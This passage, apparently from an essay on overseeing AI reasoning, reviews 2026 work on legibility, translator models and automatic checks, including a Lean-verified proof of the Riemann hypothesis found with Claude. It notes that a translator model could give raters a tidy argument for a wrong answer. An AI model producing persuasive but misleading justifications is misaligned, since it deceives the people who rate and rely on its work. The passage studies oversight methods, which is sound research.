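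One way to avoid the legibility tax is to separate solving a problem from explaining the solution. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained a solver for accuracy and froze it. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a smaller verifier could check it, while keeping the same final answer. The solver was right on 57.0% of the test problems and the translator on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single prover trained to do both jobs.

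That last figure may exaggerate the benefit, since Kim and Lee did not let the single prover reason before writing its solution, which they acknowledge could explain part of its low score. They also ran no tests with people, and relied on their own impression that the translations became shorter and better organised. The translator copies the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so it could give raters a tidy argument for an incorrect answer.

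Models' reasoning may not become easier to follow as models improve. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the start of a stronger model's reasoning and checked whether they could finish the problem. Across 12 open-weight reasoning models, the more accurate ones tended to help slightly less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last in how much its reasoning helped. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate and helped the most. The study used only problems that all 12 models had solved, and people may need different help than small models do.

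### A proof that a simple program can check

A simple program can check some claims because checking them takes no judgement. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) uses such a program to test the mathematical identities in a model's reasoning while the model is still writing. Each check takes about a fortieth of a second and uses no language model. The paper suggests training models to state more intermediate claims in a form that a program can test, even when the final answer doesn't need them.

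The most extreme case so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. At 17 million lines, it is too long for a person to review line by line. No one had to, because it is written in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step.

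The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had to establish:

- The formal statement really expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted this statement.
- Alpöge's files compile without errors.
- What the files prove is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
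- Every step of the proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, confirmed this.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written checker accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes. Such checkers apply a fixed set of logical rules. They can't discover a proof like this one, and they don't need to recognise a clever idea or a misleading argument. The policy is far more capable than the checker, but a stronger policy is no more likely to get an invalid step accepted.

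The checkers could contain mistakes, so it helps that there are several. Two also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false statement, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. People still have to read the statement and confirm that it means what it should.

Such a check shows that the result is true but not why. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports his own successful checks of all 175,187 files and offers a draft guide for human readers. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long but still did not prove the central inequality. It reduced the inequality to thirteen hypotheses, which it did not fully prove either. Someone who only wanted to know whether the proof was correct did not have to wait for the guide.

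Leike used a theorem-proving system as his example of AI work that people could trust without following it. But for most of the work that raters judge, nobody can write down exactly what a good answer requires. A formal check of a summary would need a precise rule for which omissions matter, and medical advice depends on facts about the patient that no logical rule can supply. Wen and colleagues consider tasks with subjective or complicated criteria, such as business strategy and product design, more common in practice than tasks with a definite answer.

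Tests can show whether a computer program gives the expected output, but someone has to choose the tests, and it is easy to choose badly, as the many faulty tests in BigCodeBench show. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would avoid this difficulty because mathematicians already agree on the statement to be proved.

Many answers contain parts that a program could check. In a business plan, it could check the arithmetic and compare the quoted sales figures with the company's accounts. The rater and the critic would still have to decide whether customers are likely to pay the proposed price.
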